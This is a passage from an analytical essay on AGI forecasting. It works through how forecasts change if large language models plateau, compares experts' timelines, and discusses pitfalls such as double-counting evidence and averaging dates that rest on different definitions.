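None of the dates in the table assumes that LLMs plateau, but we can still use them to put an upper limit on the chance of AGI by a given year if LLMs do plateau. An unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts with and without a plateau. If a plateau makes AGI by some year less likely, as almost everyone assumes, then the chance given a plateau must be below that average. For example, a person who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 overall can't consistently give it more than 20% if LLMs plateau.

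The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts therefore do not support the strong claim that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s even after a plateau. The AI Impacts answers give a much higher upper limit of 50% by 2042. This reasoning is exact only for one person's forecasts, but it should hold approximately for a group.

Surveys could ask about a plateau directly by adding one sentence to the questionnaire. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked about the opposite case, faster progress. Its organisers asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in 2018–2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. When the organisers told them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably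 for the superforecasters, since the experts were already above that.

### Forecasts from people who doubt LLMs

Greenblatt is one of the few forecasters to give an explicit percentage for the plateau case, 20% over the ten years from mid-2025. Most sceptics give a single date or range.

| Who | Forecast | What they count as AGI | Conditional on a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | About 20% within ten years | Not defined | Yes |
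| Byrnes (2025) | Probably 5–25 years | AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year without help | In effect |
| Sutskever (2025) | 5–20 years | AI that learns as well as a person and so becomes superhuman | In effect |
| LeCun (2024) | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Human-level AI | In effect |
| Karpathy (2025) | About a decade | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as a person, mainly in knowledge work | No |
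| Benson-Tilsen (2023) | 3–10% within 10–15 years, median around 2075 | AI that changes the world the way humanity does | No |
| Author on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) | Under 0.1% within seven years | AI that matches people in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and creativity | No |
| Marcus (2026) | Disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI | Flexible intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a person's | No date to condition |

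"In effect" means the person expects AGI to come from something other than today's LLMs. If someone is 95% sure of a plateau, their conditional and unconditional forecasts are almost the same. For example, if they gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance after a plateau and an 80% chance otherwise, their overall forecast would be 23%.

The table should include Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, only with a qualification. In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said current systems lack continual learning and other abilities, but he expected researchers to add them through steady work over about ten years. A forecaster who counts the resulting system as an LLM would put his ten-year estimate in the no-plateau branch. The table also includes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, because people often cite him in this debate, but his objection to Astra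 is a judgement about the present.

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, has by far the lowest estimate. Its author gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years of October 2025 and is over 95% confident of this. These two figures are hard to reconcile. If the author has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the true chance of AGI averages even 5% in those cases, those cases alone contribute 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%, which is already above 0.1%. Davidson's base-rate formula, which ignores everything AI can do, gives just under 2% for the same seven years.

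The author's best argument is that even if somebody found a new paradigm soon, getting from the first idea to a working AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely. A commenter replied that LLMs were little more than a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author answered that LLMs still weren't AGI by then. People with short timelines expected them to need another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14.

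At that pace, a paradigm discovered in 2028 would produce AGI between 2037 and 2042. The commenter, like Byrnes, thinks the next paradigm will develop faster because it can use what companies built for LLMs. The author doubts that tools for deep learning would help much with a different approach. General tools for managing large computing jobs should work with almost any algorithm, but software that speeds up transformers may not. This dispute affects the forecast substantially, but neither position comes close to justifying 0.1%.

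### Working through the mixture

If the chance of a plateau is 50%, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% without a plateau and 20% with one (both made-up figures), the mixture formula gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time, over ranges that people in this debate might defend.

| Input that changes | Range | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a plateau | 25% to 75% | 65% down to 35% |
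| AGI by 2035 without a plateau | 50% to 90% | 35% up to 55% |
| AGI by 2035 with a plateau | 5% to 40% | 43% up to 60% |

The chance of a plateau matters most here, partly because it has the widest range and partly because each point has a slightly larger effect. Raising it by ten points lowers the total by six points, while raising either of the other inputs by ten points raises the total by five. The size of its effect depends on how much a plateau would reduce the chance of AGI by 2035. If that chance were 30% without a plateau and 20% with one, raising the chance of a plateau from 25% to 75% would lower the total by only five points.

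The order is different for a convinced sceptic, who puts the chance of a plateau at 90%. The total is then 26%, and adding ten points to the plateau branch raises it by nine points, while adding ten to the other branch raises it by one. To improve the forecast, a sceptic should therefore study how long the search for a new approach would take. Someone who is undecided has more to learn from evidence about whether LLMs are enough.

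One can also use the formula to work backwards from a forecast to the beliefs behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Suppose one of them thinks the chance is 80% if LLMs suffice and 5% if they don't. To reach 20% overall, that expert must put the chance of a plateau at 80%. An expert with the same overall forecast who thinks a plateau is only 50% likely can give at most a 40% chance of AGI by 2039 if LLMs suffice, and so must expect slow progress whether or not LLMs plateau.

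### Counting the same evidence twice

Rapid growth in computation makes it more likely that LLMs will be enough to reach AGI. It also brings AGI closer if they are, and allows more experiments if they aren't. A forecaster who hears that companies are building data centres faster than expected might therefore change all three inputs, lowering the chance of a plateau from 50% to 40% and raising the chance of AGI by a given date from 80% to 85% without a plateau and from 20% to 25% with one. The overall chance of AGI by that date would then rise from 50% to 61%.

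This can be legitimate, but only if each change describes a separate effect. A chip that is training a larger LLM isn't available for a brain-scale run on something else, so the forecaster has to decide how many of the new chips go to each. Forecasters can also easily add an effect that an estimate already includes. For example, Davidson's 15% chance of AGI by 2036 already allows for growth in computation, so raising it because computation is growing counts that growth twice.

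Averaging several people's forecasts creates a similar problem. Noosphere89's comment cites Greenblatt's, and most of the models based on growth in computation use the same trends from Epoch AI. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the variance of their average is

r + (1 − r)/n

times the variance of a single forecast. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 0.84. The five are worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones.

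### A plateau would itself be evidence

Greenblatt's 25% limit can't be used directly in the plateau branch because it doesn't account for LLMs. A forecast conditional on a plateau has to include their failure as evidence about how hard AGI is.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AGI needs either a few more ideas or many:

| | Few ideas missing | Many ideas missing |
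|---|---|---|
| Weight before anyone knows whether LLMs plateau | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that LLMs plateau | 30% | 90% |
| Weight after a plateau | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that another approach reaches AGI by 2035 | 35% | 5% |

The plateau lowers the chance that another approach succeeds by 2035 from 20% to 12.5% (0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 5%). Nothing about the other approaches has changed, and the estimate falls only because the plateau makes it more likely that many ideas are missing.

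The effect could go the other way if LLMs get very far before they plateau. If they automated most research and failed only at learning on the job, that would be good reason to think little is missing. Greenblatt allows for this when he says his 20% depends on how progress fizzles. A forecaster should say which kind of plateau they have in mind, or give a number for each.

If a plateau becomes clear only in mid-2030, half of Greenblatt's ten-year window will have passed. At a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance of AGI over ten years implies about an 11% chance over the remaining five.

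### Averaging dates for different things

The seven dates in the survey table average 2047. This average isn't a forecast of anything, because the table mixes automated programming, office work and all human labour. Dropping the row about occupations moves the average to 2038.

Even specialists can confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI Impacts' main question as being about machines that do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' main question is about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much more demanding standard.

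Choosing one definition and one year, turning each forecast into a probability of AGI by that year, and averaging the probabilities is safer. This method can also include people who think AGI will never happen, who have no date to average. A forecast of something easier than AGI needs an added estimate of how long AGI would take after that. For the plateau case, that estimate can't simply come from the LLM trend. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and be close to the best that LLMs ever do, in which case Kokotajlo's date would be little help in predicting AGI.

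### Weighting the two biological anchors

Greenblatt and Wyeth agreed to put some weight near one lifetime of computation (1e24 FLOP) and some near evolution's (1e41 FLOP), with nearness measured on a logarithmic scale. Every factor of ten counts equally on that scale, so both estimates affect the result. An ordinary average of the two figures would be 5e40 FLOP, and the lifetime estimate would make no visible difference to it.

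But neither of them gave weights or said what they thought of the 17 orders of magnitude in between. Their agreement fits quite different forecasts. One way to compare these is to ask how likely AGI is to need less than 1e30 FLOP, an amount that companies might be able to afford by the early 2030s:

| How the forecaster spreads the probability | Chance that AGI needs under 1e30 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Half close to one lifetime, half close to evolution | 50% |
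| Evenly from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP | 35% |
| A bell curve around the halfway point, 3e32, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude | 20% |

The first row is closest to what Greenblatt described. It implies that the odds of AGI are unusually high while companies are covering the range near one lifetime, and then very low for a long time. No budget reaches 1e38 FLOP, and even if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, bringing 1e41 FLOP down to 1e30 would take 23 years.

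It also means that failed attempts should shift weight towards evolution. A forecaster who starts from equal weights and has ruled out half of the lifetime range should give that range a weight of 33%, and one who has ruled out nine-tenths of it should give it 9%. After a plateau, it is hard to decide how much has been ruled out, because nearly all the large runs so far have tested LLMs.

AGI requires a suitable algorithm as well as enough computation. If Greenblatt put 60% of his weight near one lifetime and expected nothing from the rest within ten years, his 20% would imply a one in three chance that somebody finds such an algorithm in that time. If he put 40% there, the chance would be one in two. Wyeth could accept the same weights and still give a much lower forecast, because he mainly doubts that anyone will find the algorithm so soon.
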